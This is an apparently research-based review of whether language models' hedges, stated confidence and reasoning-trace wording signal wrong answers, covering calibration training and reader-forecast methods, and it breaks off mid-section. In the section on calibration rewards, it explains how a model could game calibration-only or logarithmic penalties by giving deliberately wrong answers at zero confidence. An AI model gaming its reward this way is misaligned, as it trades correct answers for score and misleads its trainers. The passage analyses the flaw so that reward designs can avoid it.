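Of all the answers, 44% were wrong, so the odds that an answer was wrong were 518 to 651, or 0.80. A hedge has a likelihood ratio of 24.7 / 11.1, or about 2.2, which raises those odds to about 1.8. Hedged answers were therefore wrong 64% of the time. Unhedged answers were wrong 40% of the time, only four percentage points less than answers overall.

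The link between hedging and error is unlikely to be due to chance, since it remained clear after the researchers allowed for differences between questions and models. Checking the 200 hedged answers would find 128 errors, compared with about 89 in 200 answers chosen at random. But it would miss most of the errors, because 390 were among the other 969 answers. The models hedged so rarely that even if all 200 hedges had been on wrong answers, they would have marked only 39% of the errors.

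The three levels of wording gave an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Splitting the answers only into hedged and unhedged gave 0.57, so treating assertive answers as a separate group did not help.

Gemma 4 left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, and Nemotron left 83%. The paper does not report what share of its right answers each model hedged. Gemma 4 may have hedged more of those too, so its hedges are not necessarily more informative.

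### Guesses at incomplete questions

When the main referent was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. These rates cover different sets of questions because the models answered only some of the incomplete ones, but the same pattern appears in the 469 cases where a model answered both versions. In 97 of these cases, the model got only the complete version right, and in 20 it got only the incomplete version right. Many guesses were right, probably because some of the incomplete questions still gave strong clues.

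Wrong answers made up 38.5% of all replies to complete questions and 34.5% of replies to incomplete ones. The share was lower for incomplete questions because the models sometimes asked for clarification instead of answering. But an answer to an incomplete question is less reliable, and a user may not be able to tell. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

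In the study by Sadi and colleagues, models hedged more when a question was incomplete and they had to guess, but they still left most guesses unmarked. Hedging rose from about 14% of all answers to complete questions to 22% for incomplete ones. Among right answers, it rose from 8.2% to 16.4%, and these hedges were appropriate because a guess deserves a hedge even if it turns out to be right. The paper's conclusion that the wording of a guess does not reveal that it is one is therefore slightly too strong. However, hedges were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when questions were incomplete, with the likelihood ratio falling from 2.7 to 1.7. An unhedged answer to an incomplete question was wrong almost half the time.

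When a question is incomplete, stating the assumption behind the answer is a better warning than a hedge. "If you mean Geronimo, he was an Apache" shows the user what to check, unlike "I think he was an Apache." Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) stated the assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

### Problems with the scoring

The 75.3% figure probably overstates how many errors came without any sign of doubt. "Likely" is usually defined as a hedge, but the researchers put it and "generally" in the same category as plain statements. That category included 73.2% of wrong answers, and the paper does not show how many of them contained such words.

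The raters also had to redo the hedging scores, because their agreement on a sample they both scored was only 0.498 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They reread the definitions and scored the answers again, as their plan allowed, and then agreed on all 359. Perfect agreement is unusual for a judgement about tone. The raters may have settled on a simple rule about particular words, which would make the scores consistent but not necessarily valid.

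This problem occurred in the study itself. Both raters had counted many requests for clarification as wrong answers, so they agreed with each other while departing from their own rules. Before the analysis, the team reclassified 247 replies, 238 of them to incomplete questions, with an AI system helping in the review. The correction seems right, since asking which chief the user means is not a factual error. Without it, the error rate for incomplete questions could have been as high as 68% instead of 52%. The share of errors with a hedge might also have been higher, because requests for clarification often begin with phrases such as "I'm not sure".

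Preregistration protects the findings on wording less than those on error rates. The researchers specified how large a difference in error rates would support their hypothesis, but for wording they predicted only that a model "still sounds sure of itself" when it is wrong, without saying how often.

The settings may have affected hedging as well. The researchers switched reasoning off in the Gemma models and used the lowest available setting for the other three. With more reasoning, the models might have detected more of the missing information. The instruction to be concise may also have discouraged hedges. Another flaw mattered less: 14 questions referred to answer options that the models were not given. Without those questions, the error rate still rose from 34.1% to 48.8% when the referent was missing.

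### Commercial models and other clues in the text

Sadi and colleagues didn't test commercial models, which may hedge for different reasons. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,365 questions about MRI scanning, without answer options. About 40% of the commercial models' answers were wrong, compared with 63% of Llama's. Adding a note to questions about one manufacturer's scanners to say which scanner to assume cut the share of hedged replies from 1.7% to 0.07%.

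Missing context therefore seems to have caused most of those hedges. The note did not supply the answers, and the models were right on only 14% to 30% of the questions about operating these scanners. But the count may include only replies that avoided a definite answer, so milder hedges such as "probably" could have been more common.

A text can contain clues to its correctness even if its hedges are uninformative. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a program trained to estimate whether a language model's answer is right. Its AUROC was 0.863 on the original answers, 0.864 after the researchers removed hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", and 0.857 after they added some. The added hedges lowered the program's estimated probability that an answer was right by about 0.06 on average, but hardly changed how it ranked the answers. The program could also separate right from wrong answers to the same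 question, with an AUROC of 0.73, so it was not just recognising difficult questions.

### Whether a phrase keeps its accuracy

Hedges might be more useful if readers could learn what each phrase means when a particular model writes it. For example, if GPT-4o's answers were right 80% of the time whenever it wrote "fairly certain", a reader could treat the phrase as a stated confidence of 80%, whatever people normally mean by it. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. For a given model and set of questions, they define

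marker confidence = right answers containing the marker / all answers containing the marker

The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open-weight models on seven datasets covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, medicine and law. The prompt told the models to include one epistemic marker in each answer. Models may use the same phrases differently when nobody asks for them.

The researchers measured how often answers containing each marker were correct on one group of questions, and used that rate as the marker's expected accuracy on another group. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap in percentage points between expected and actual accuracy.

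| Source of the expected accuracy | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Markers, same dataset | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Markers, different dataset | 17.7 | 11.8 |
| Stated number | 16.6 | 7.6 |

The markers transferred fairly well to new questions of the same kind, but the error roughly doubled on a different dataset. Liu and colleagues say that markers within a dataset always had a smaller error than stated numbers, but asking for a number worked slightly better for GPT-4o.

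The accuracy of answers containing a given marker shifts between datasets partly because the datasets differ in difficulty. It rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.76. This can happen even if the model's use of hedges never changes, because the accuracy of hedged answers also depends on the base rate of errors. A reader who knew how hard the questions were could correct for this, but most readers don't know.

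The order of the markers is a better test of consistency, because difficulty alone need not change it. If "fairly certain" goes with more accurate answers than "possibly" on medical questions, it should do so on legal ones too. The average rank correlation between datasets was only 0.21. Rare phrases do not seem to be the main reason for the low correlation, since the average was still 0.21 when the researchers raised the minimum number of uses from 10 to 100. However, many markers had similar accuracy, so even a small change could reverse their order.

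Liu and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that models fail to express strong doubt, noting that in only 4 of 49 combinations of model and dataset did any common marker have an accuracy below 10%. This standard is unfair because all the questions were yes/no or multiple-choice, so pure guessing would be right between 20% and 50% of the time. Answers honestly marked "I have no idea" should therefore be right about that often.

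More accurate models used markers more consistently across datasets. The comparison covers only seven models, and when a model does well on every dataset, its markers' accuracy can vary less.

### Whether a phrase matches a model's consistency

A model might also use a phrase consistently to express its own level of certainty, even if that certainty is often misplaced. Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They had a model answer each question 20 more times, and another model checked whether the new answers contradicted the original. If 5 of the 20 clearly contradicted a sentence in the original and the rest agreed with it, that sentence's internal confidence was 0.75. A phrase's "marker internal confidence" is the average of these scores over all the sentences that contain it.

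This measures how reliably a model repeats itself, so a model that made the same mistake 20 times would score 1. The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. The table gives some results for Qwen3-32B.

| Phrase | SimpleQA (difficult facts) | PopQA (facts about people and works) | HaluEval (detecting false claims) | SciQ (science exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
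| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The same word can accompany very different levels of consistency. When Qwen3-32B wrote "possibly" about science, its answers were more consistent than when it wrote "likely" about difficult facts. The ranking of words by consistency varied less across datasets than the levels did. "Possibly" was always at or near the bottom, although "might" ranked first on SimpleQA. Across the 13 models, predictions based on a phrase's average consistency were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets.

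Some of this variation may come from the prompt, which told the models to hedge and to give only the hedged answer. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks is "likely" to be carbon dioxide, although its internal confidence was 1.00. Without the instruction, it might well have stated this plainly and used "likely" only for harder questions. If so, unrequested hedges could be more consistent than the hedges in these results.

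The method also counts some words that express no doubt. GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans are "often" more hostile to algae, and the program recorded "often" as an epistemic marker. The word describes how frequently something happens, not how sure the author is, so there is little reason to expect it to match the model's consistency.

Much of the consistency in how the models ranked their phrases across datasets came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. The median rank correlation between datasets was 0.77 when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, but 0.39 when they left it out. For GPT-5, the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.33. A reader can therefore learn something from whether GPT-5 hedges, but much less from whether it chose "probably" or "possibly".

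Larger models in the same family generally associated each phrase with a more stable level of internal confidence across datasets. But the levels for different phrases were no easier to tell apart, and were often closer together.

### Learning what each phrase is worth

A developer could use a model's hedges without assuming that they have their ordinary meaning. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases from earlier psychological studies. They then had a program learn a value for each phrase from a model's right and wrong answers. An answer's score is the average value of the phrases in it. The program also pulls the values of similarly worded phrases closer together, so that a few lucky answers don't give a rare phrase an extreme value.

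The learned values worked better than the human ones. When GPT-4o solved school mathematics problems, scores based on human values had an AUROC of 0.41. This is worse than chance, so the answers that would sound more doubtful to a person were more often right. With learned values, the AUROC rose to about 0.6. On the science questions in SciQ it reached 0.70, against the 0.56 Sadi and colleagues found for unrequested hedges. The last two figures are not directly comparable, because the models and questions differed and Duan and colleagues gave the models a list of phrases to use.

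Some of the individual values look strange. People read "very likely" as a probability of about 85%, but the value learned for GPT-4o on SciQ was 0.355. The value for "likely" was 0, and the value for "absolutely certain" was 1. Taken literally, a value of 0 would mean that GPT-4o is always wrong when it writes "likely". The values are more plausible as a ranking, though it is surprising that "likely" and "very likely" rank below "I think". With only 300 training questions from each dataset, even this ranking could partly be due to chance.

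Values learned from one model's answers also worked on other models, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72. That test used only one dataset, so it does not show that the values would carry over to another subject. Markers shifted so much between datasets in the other two studies that a developer would be wise to learn new values for each kind of task.

Such values cannot be used for answers that contain no marker. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system whose answers include a part based on the model's own knowledge, and groups those parts by how strongly the model hedged them. The system wrote no hedge word in 67% of its answers when it used a Qwen model, and in 29% when it used Llama.

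## Confidence statements from models trained to be calibrated

Without calibration training, a model's hedges are only weak signs of error, and people who rate its answers may even reward it for sounding sure. A developer can train the model to state its confidence and score each statement by whether the model's answer was correct. This is easiest for questions with known answers, because a program can do the scoring.

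### How a calibration reward works

Developers often train models on such questions by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the correct answers instead of human ratings. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.70 whatever confidence it states, so stating 100% doesn't reduce its reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this by subtracting the answer's Brier score as a penalty:

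reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the expected results for the model with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
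| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

More generally, a model that has probability p of being right and states confidence q gets an average reward of p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

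The reward needs both parts because, with the penalty alone, a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, while a model that honestly stated 70% confidence would lose 0.21 on average. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could encourage such deliberate wrong answers.

Under the logarithmic score, another standard penalty, a model can score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer than by trying to be right. This penalty subtracts the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so earns 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1, the reward for a right answer.

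### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two passages. They removed one or both of those passages from two thirds of the questions. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence number. They trained another copy on 15,000 maths problems.

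The table compares ordinary training (before the arrow) with the calibration reward (after it). Calibration error is again in percentage points.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 37 → 3 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 46 → 21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Maths | Maths | 72.9% → 72.7% | 26 → 10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
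| Maths | Five other datasets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 49 → 25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

Stated confidence was uninformative after ordinary training but became moderately informative with the new reward, with little loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, the model may have partly learned to notice missing passages, which is easier than finding a mistake in its own reasoning. But the AUROC was almost as high on the six other datasets, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

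The calibration reward reduced calibration error much more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty did. On HotpotQA, the instruction reduced the ordinarily trained model's error only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the reward had an error of 9 points even without the analysis.

Other signals could separate right from wrong answers just as well on familiar questions. On HotpotQA, the probabilities that the ordinarily trained model assigned to the words of its answers were badly calibrated but gave an AUROC of 0.72. On maths, a second model trained to predict errors reached 0.78. Training with the calibration reward had a clearer advantage on new subjects, where these alternatives scored between 0.52 and 0.60.

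Stated confidence was also inconsistent on new subjects. If a question has only one right answer, a model's stated confidence in the different answers it gives on repeated attempts should add up to no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets, so the model sometimes stated confidence in contradictory answers.

### Low calibration error without useful confidence

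The Brier score can be used to detect a model that is calibrated only because it gives every answer the same confidence. If a model is right 55% of the time and always states 55%, its Brier score is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. An equally accurate model whose confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones should score lower.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on maths with the reward that Damani and colleagues proposed. The table again shows results for ordinary training before each arrow. The last column is calculated from the accuracy after calibration training.

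| Model | Tested on | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score after training | Brier score of one constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 56.9% → 54.8% | 40 → 22 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | New subjects | 47.6% → 46.0% | 50 → 20 | 0.50 → 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | Maths | 66.6% → 66.0% | 32 → 16 | 0.66 → 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | New subjects | 47.2% → 51.0% | 48 → 22 | 0.55 → 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
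| Llama-8B | Maths | 59.5% → 52.1% | 35 → 29 | 0.51 → 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Llama-8B | New subjects | 40.5% → 42.1% | 53 → 28 | 0.52 → 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on maths fell by about half, but by the Brier score its stated confidence was no better than giving 55% for every answer. Much of the improvement probably came from lowering confidence in general, rather than in the wrong answers specifically. Calibration error can therefore fall a lot without stated confidence becoming much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Giving the same figure for every answer is not a practical alternative on a new subject, because nobody knows the accuracy in advance.

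Llama-8B had the opposite problem on maths. Its stated confidence was off by 29 points on average but separated right from wrong answers well.

Llama-8B's accuracy on maths was also more than seven points lower than with ordinary training. The proof by Damani and colleagues shows which answers earn the highest reward, but it does not guarantee that training will find them.

Damani and colleagues' results look better by the same test. Their models beat a constant in three of the four comparisons, but the maths-trained model did worse than the constant on new subjects (0.28 against 0.25). When Lee and Lee also trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, its calibration error fell from 43 to 7 points, but its AUROC reached only 0.57, well below the 0.69 in the original study. The fall in calibration error therefore seems easier to reproduce than the gain in informativeness. Both teams used only small models,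 and the better results for Qwen3-8B suggest that the starting model matters.

Lee and Lee's own method asks the model for a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. The reward falls with the squared gap between the two numbers when the answer is right, and with the square of the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, the method recovered most of the lost accuracy on maths and reduced calibration error on new subjects from 20 to 16 points, but the AUROC on those subjects stayed at 0.54.

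One possible reason is that the new reward is no longer highest when a model states its true chance of being right. If each extra penalty has a weight of 0.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating about 63%. Such understatement would improve the calibration of an overconfident model without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones. Understatement cannot be the full explanation, because Qwen3-8B's AUROC on maths rose from 0.76 to 0.83.

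### Long answers and the reader's forecasts

A single confidence score cannot describe a paragraph that makes ten claims. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, proposed judging the confidence in such a paragraph by the forecasts it leads readers to make. After reading it, a person gives a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The paragraph is calibrated for that reader if the answers they consider 70% likely are right 70% of the time.

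The team trained Meta's Llama 2 7B in two steps. First, the model wrote several paragraphs on the same topic, and another language model summarised them, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often. The team trained Llama to imitate these summaries. Then they used reinforcement learning, where the reward was the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the correct answer. Being deliberately wrong at 0% confidence does not get a high reward here, because the paragraph has to lead the reader towards the right answer.

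The table compares a version of the model trained only for factual accuracy (before the arrow) with the calibrated version (after it). The training questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated readers | 63.3% → 64.7% | 37 → 11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% → 60.1% | 40 → 12 |
| Science exam questions, simulated readers | 56.1% → 56.9% | 44 → 21 |
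| Biomedical questions, simulated readers | 38.0% → 38.9% | 62 → 34 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9% → 46.8% | 60 → 27 |

The comparison model was easy to beat on calibration, because simply expressing some doubt would have reduced its error. It was wrong about 37% of the time on TriviaQA and had a calibration error of 37 points, as happens when readers treat everything in a text as certain. The version that had only imitated the summaries is a fairer comparison. Its error was 17 points, and the second step reduced the error by another 6 points.

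Band and colleagues plotted accuracy at each level of confidence to check that the model was not giving every answer the same confidence. The calibrated model used a wide range of levels and was right more often at the higher ones. This is better evidence that the model's confidence is useful than the averages alone.

Biographies were a harder test because the model had not trained on them and every claim counted separately. The remaining error of 27 points is large. The team acknowledges that part of the gain in accuracy came from less precise claims, which are more likely to be true.

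Long answers can also leave it unclear what a percentage refers to. In one biography, the model gave 75% confidence that an engineer had been chief designer for Formula 1 teams "like Ferrari and McLaren". A reader cannot tell whether the 75% applies to each team or to both together.

### What number "fairly likely" stands for

Researchers have to turn a phrase such as "fairly likely" into a number before they can measure its calibration. For the biographies, Band and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 2 a short list of phrases with typical probabilities from a 1990 study of people. Claude used the list as a guide for phrases not on it.

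A language model can also rate the whole claim. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to score how decisive each claim sounded from 0 to 1. For 300 short answers with added hedges, its scores correlated at 0.67 with people's average ratings of the hedges. An earlier scoring method reached only 0.21 on the same answers, so the choice of model and instructions can greatly affect the result. The 0.67 may be slightly too high, because the same ratings were used to pick the best of several combinations of model and instructions.

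Both methods give each phrase or claim a single number, which hides disagreement between readers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead represents its meaning as a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. The curve has an average and a concentration, which is higher when readers agree more. Suppose readers take "fairly likely" to mean 70% on average. Their readings would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points if the concentration were 50, and about 19 if it were 5. In the second case, many readers would take the phrase to mean less than 55% or more than 85%.

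Readers disagree about what a phrase like "fairly likely" means, which limits how well it can be calibrated. If half of readers take it to mean 50% and half take it to mean 90%, a model that uses it for claims that are right 70% of the time is calibrated on average, but every reader's estimate is off by 20 points. A percentage avoids this particular problem.

Yeh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people attach different probabilities to the same expression, but their own curves do not directly measure how much people differ. They used three small language models in place of human readers, and each model scored every text three times. The team checked these scores against human ratings, but language models could still agree with each other more, or less, than people do. Band and colleagues used human readers, but their study does not establish how much people differ either, because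 many of the paragraphs contained explicit percentages.

### Better hedges without retraining

Developers can also try to improve a model's hedges without changing the model. MetaFaith does this with a prompt that describes the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. Liu and colleagues tested the prompt on ten datasets and found that it largely preserved accuracy.

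Their score compares how decisive a claim sounds with how consistently the model repeats it, measured much as in the study by Liu and Cohan. A perfect match scores 1, and every level of consistency counts equally. On the PopQA questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 when simply asked to express uncertainty and 0.75 with MetaFaith. It scored about 0.69 with prompts that included the examples of hedges but not the description of self-awareness, so the examples seem to account for most of the gain.

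A score of 0.75 does not by itself show that the model hedged the right claims. A model that sounded exactly half sure of everything would also score about 0.75, because the average gap between 0.5 and numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 0.25. However, people preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons, which suggests that the hedges were more than indiscriminate caution.

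The score also doesn't measure correctness, since a model can repeat the same mistake consistently. Across datasets, the score was usually only weakly related to calibration error, so a developer who wants hedges to indicate likely mistakes has to test for that separately.

Yeh and colleagues used questions with known answers to adjust the hedges. Their system first estimates confidence in an answer, for example from how many of 20 attempts agree with it. It then corrects the estimate. If answers to the known questions with an estimate of 90% are right only 75% of the time, it lowers 90% to about 75%. Finally, it looks up hedges whose curves fit the corrected estimate, and a language model rewrites the answer with them.

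The tests covered answers from five open-weight models on three datasets. When the estimate came from agreement between attempts, rewriting reduced calibration error by 45% to 59% on new questions from the same dataset. The reduction was 30% to 62% when the correction came from a different dataset. These reductions are relative, so a 50% reduction would lower an error of 40 points to 20.

The three language models that stood in for readers when the team measured the hedges also judged the rewritten answers, so the system may have chosen hedges that suit those models better than they suit people. A test in which people made forecasts from the rewritten answers, as in the study by Band and colleagues, would show how much of the improvement holds for human readers.

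Correcting the estimates this way also normally leaves their order unchanged, so a wrong answer that started with a higher estimate than a right one will still have a higher estimate afterwards. The correction can make "fairly likely" closer to the truth on average, but readers can't use the hedges to identify wrong answers any better than they could with the original estimates.

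## Uncertainty words in models' reasoning traces

Many recent models write out their working before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can contain doubts that don't appear in the answer. A model might write "maybe the other formula applies", guess between two results and then state one without a hedge. Counting such words is also much easier than training a model to state its confidence accurately.

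### Doubt and sentiment in two models' traces

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, tested whether a trace's length, sentiment and vocabulary indicate that the answer is wrong. They chose DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet because both models' complete traces were available. The models correctly answered about 70% of 4,428 maths problems from Omni-MATH and about 9% of 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects.

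The hedging rate is the share of sentences in a trace that contain at least one hedge from a fixed list. If 6 of 60 sentences contain a word such as "might" or "perhaps", the rate is 10%. The list also includes "should", "often" and "essentially", which do not always express doubt.

The team used OpenAI's o3-mini to score the most positive and most negative moments in each trace from −1 to 1. They call the gap between the two scores sentiment volatility, and give it a plus sign if the negative moment came first and a minus sign if it came second. For example, a trace that drops to −0.2 and later rises to 0.3 has a volatility of 0.5, or −0.5 if the positive moment came first.

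The table shows the results for hedging and for two individual words. Relative accuracy is the accuracy of answers whose traces contain the word, divided by the model's overall accuracy on that test. The ± figures give 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Model | Right answers | Correlation of hedging rate with accuracy | Relative accuracy with "guess" | Relative accuracy with "stuck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
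| Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5% | −0.24 | 0.42 ± 0.06 | 0.51 ± 0.06 |
| Omni-MATH | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.1% | −0.14 | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.78 ± 0.06 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek-R1 | 8.6% | −0.10 | 0.69 ± 0.29 | 0.71 ± 0.29 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.2% | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.76 ± 0.23 | 0.81 ± 0.32 |

When DeepSeek-R1 wrote "guess" while working on an Omni-MATH problem, its answer was right about 30% of the time. The overall hedging rate was much less informative. Its strongest correlation with correctness was −0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation.

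Some of the words linked to errors probably reflect the question's subject rather than doubt. They include "positions" and "combination", which are common in discrete mathematics, the area of Omni-MATH where both models did worst. Even "certain" was linked to errors, perhaps because it often means "particular" in mathematics. The team found no word that reliably indicated a right answer on both tests.

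Sentiment helped predict accuracy only on Omni-MATH, where accuracy was highest at a sentiment volatility of about 0.1, meaning an even tone that became slightly more positive. Longer traces were less accurate on Omni-MATH, by about 6% per additional 1,000 words for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% for Claude, but length had no clear relationship with accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Why the signal weakens on very hard questions

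Part of the fall in the hedging correlations is a matter of arithmetic. For small effects,

correlation ≈ gap × √(share right × share wrong)

The correlation between hedging and correctness equals the gap between the average hedging rates for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, multiplied by the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are right. For DeepSeek-R1, the square root is about 0.45 on Omni-MATH and 0.28 on Humanity's Last Exam. If the gap had been the same on both benchmarks, the correlation would have weakened from −0.24 to −0.15 for DeepSeek-R1 and from −0.14 to −0.09 for Claude. The actual correlations on Humanity's Last Exam were weaker still, so hedges also separated right answers from wrong ones less well there.

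One likely reason is that models express doubt in almost every trace when the questions are very hard. The median hedging rate was about 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 10% on Omni-MATH. Some of the few right answers may also have been lucky guesses, with as much hedging in their traces as in those of the wrong answers.

The base rate of errors also limits how useful the signal is. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues tested a rule that flags an answer if its trace contains any of the five words most strongly linked to errors. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the table below adjusts their counts to the models' actual accuracy.

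| Test | Wrong overall | Wrong when flagged | Wrong when not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 29% | 45% | 19% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 91% | 94% | 86% |

The rule would help someone decide which answers to check first on Omni-MATH, but on Humanity's Last Exam they would have to check every answer anyway.

Much stronger models than the two in the study now exist. Humanity's Last Exam may be only moderately difficult for them, in which case uncertainty words could be more informative on that exam than they were in 2025.

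The team also trained a small neural network on 25 words linked to errors. On balanced test sets, it classified 68% of answers correctly for Omni-MATH and 61% for Humanity's Last Exam. When they trained it on one benchmark and applied it to the other, its accuracy was 61% to 62%. This suggests that the signal carries over to new questions, but the evidence is limited because the team had chosen the words for their link with errors on both benchmarks. The figures for Humanity's Last Exam are also based on only 140 answers.

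Vanhoyweghen and colleagues report that uncertainty words predicted whether an answer was right much better than the models' stated confidence did, but their comparison was unfair to stated confidence. They used it to label answers right or wrong at random, so an answer with 80% confidence had an 80% chance of being labelled right. This adds random errors that a simple cut-off would avoid.

### Right and wrong attempts at the same question

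Hard questions could cause both doubt and errors, so uncertainty words might show only that a question is hard. To control for difficulty, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, had models answer each question 100 times and compared the right and wrong attempts at the same question.

This analysis used two smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Wrong attempts contained more hedges, such as "perhaps", and more "thinking markers", such as "wait" and "hmm", relative to their length. These words therefore seem to carry information about the particular attempt as well as the question.

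Shorter attempts were also more often right, especially on difficult problems. This does not contradict the lack of a pattern on Humanity's Last Exam, because Vanhoyweghen and colleagues compared traces for different questions, some of which may need more steps.

It is less clear how well the markers work as a practical test. Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on marker counts and reported F1 scores of 0.75 for the larger model and 0.86 for the smaller one. But a classifier that labeled every answer correct would also score 0.86 if 76% of the answers were correct, and they report no such baseline. They tested the regression on held-out attempts but not on a new benchmark. They also do not say whether they kept all attempts at a question together in either the training set or the test set. If they did not, the regression may have partly learned which questions tend to produce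 which words.

### Explanations of labels for classroom talk

When models briefly explained their decisions, tentative words were also associated with errors. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro label teachers' remarks in maths lessons by teaching technique, such as restating a student's answer or asking for a reason. The models explained each label in a sentence or so, and the team compared the labels with those of trained educators.

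The team trained several classifiers to predict from the explanation alone whether a label was right. The best was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It used the frequency of individual words, giving more weight to rarer ones, and classified 81.1% of 6,110 held-out labels correctly, with an F1 of 0.83. It detected errors by GPT-5 and o3 more easily than errors by Claude.

The held-out labels came from the same lessons as the training data. All four models labelled the same material, so the classifier was probably trained on other models' explanations of many of the test utterances. The team acknowledges that the result may therefore not hold for other subjects.

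The classifier also learned many signs besides expressions of doubt. For example, when a model labeled a teacher as having restated an answer, "verbatim" in its reasoning was a good sign and "rephrase" was a bad one. These words describe what the teacher did, so they help check the label directly.

The team used LIWC to count tentative words separately and found more of them in explanations of wrong labels. This fits the results for reasoning traces, but the count includes words that express somebody else's doubt. The team's example of a model revealing uncertainty includes the words "might not be the whole volume". Those words describe an idea about a measurement that the teacher was clarifying for a student, and they express no doubt about the label.

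"Insight" words, such as "think", were also more common in errors, but they raise a similar problem. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that a model describes its own thinking when it lacks a good reason. Some of these words may instead come from vague descriptions of the lesson, since one of the example errors mentions the students' "thinking".

### Hedges and checks in newer models

The closest replication on newer models measured whether a trace answers its doubts with checks. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, defined a hedge-to-verify ratio:

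ratio = number of hedges / (number of checking phrases + 1)

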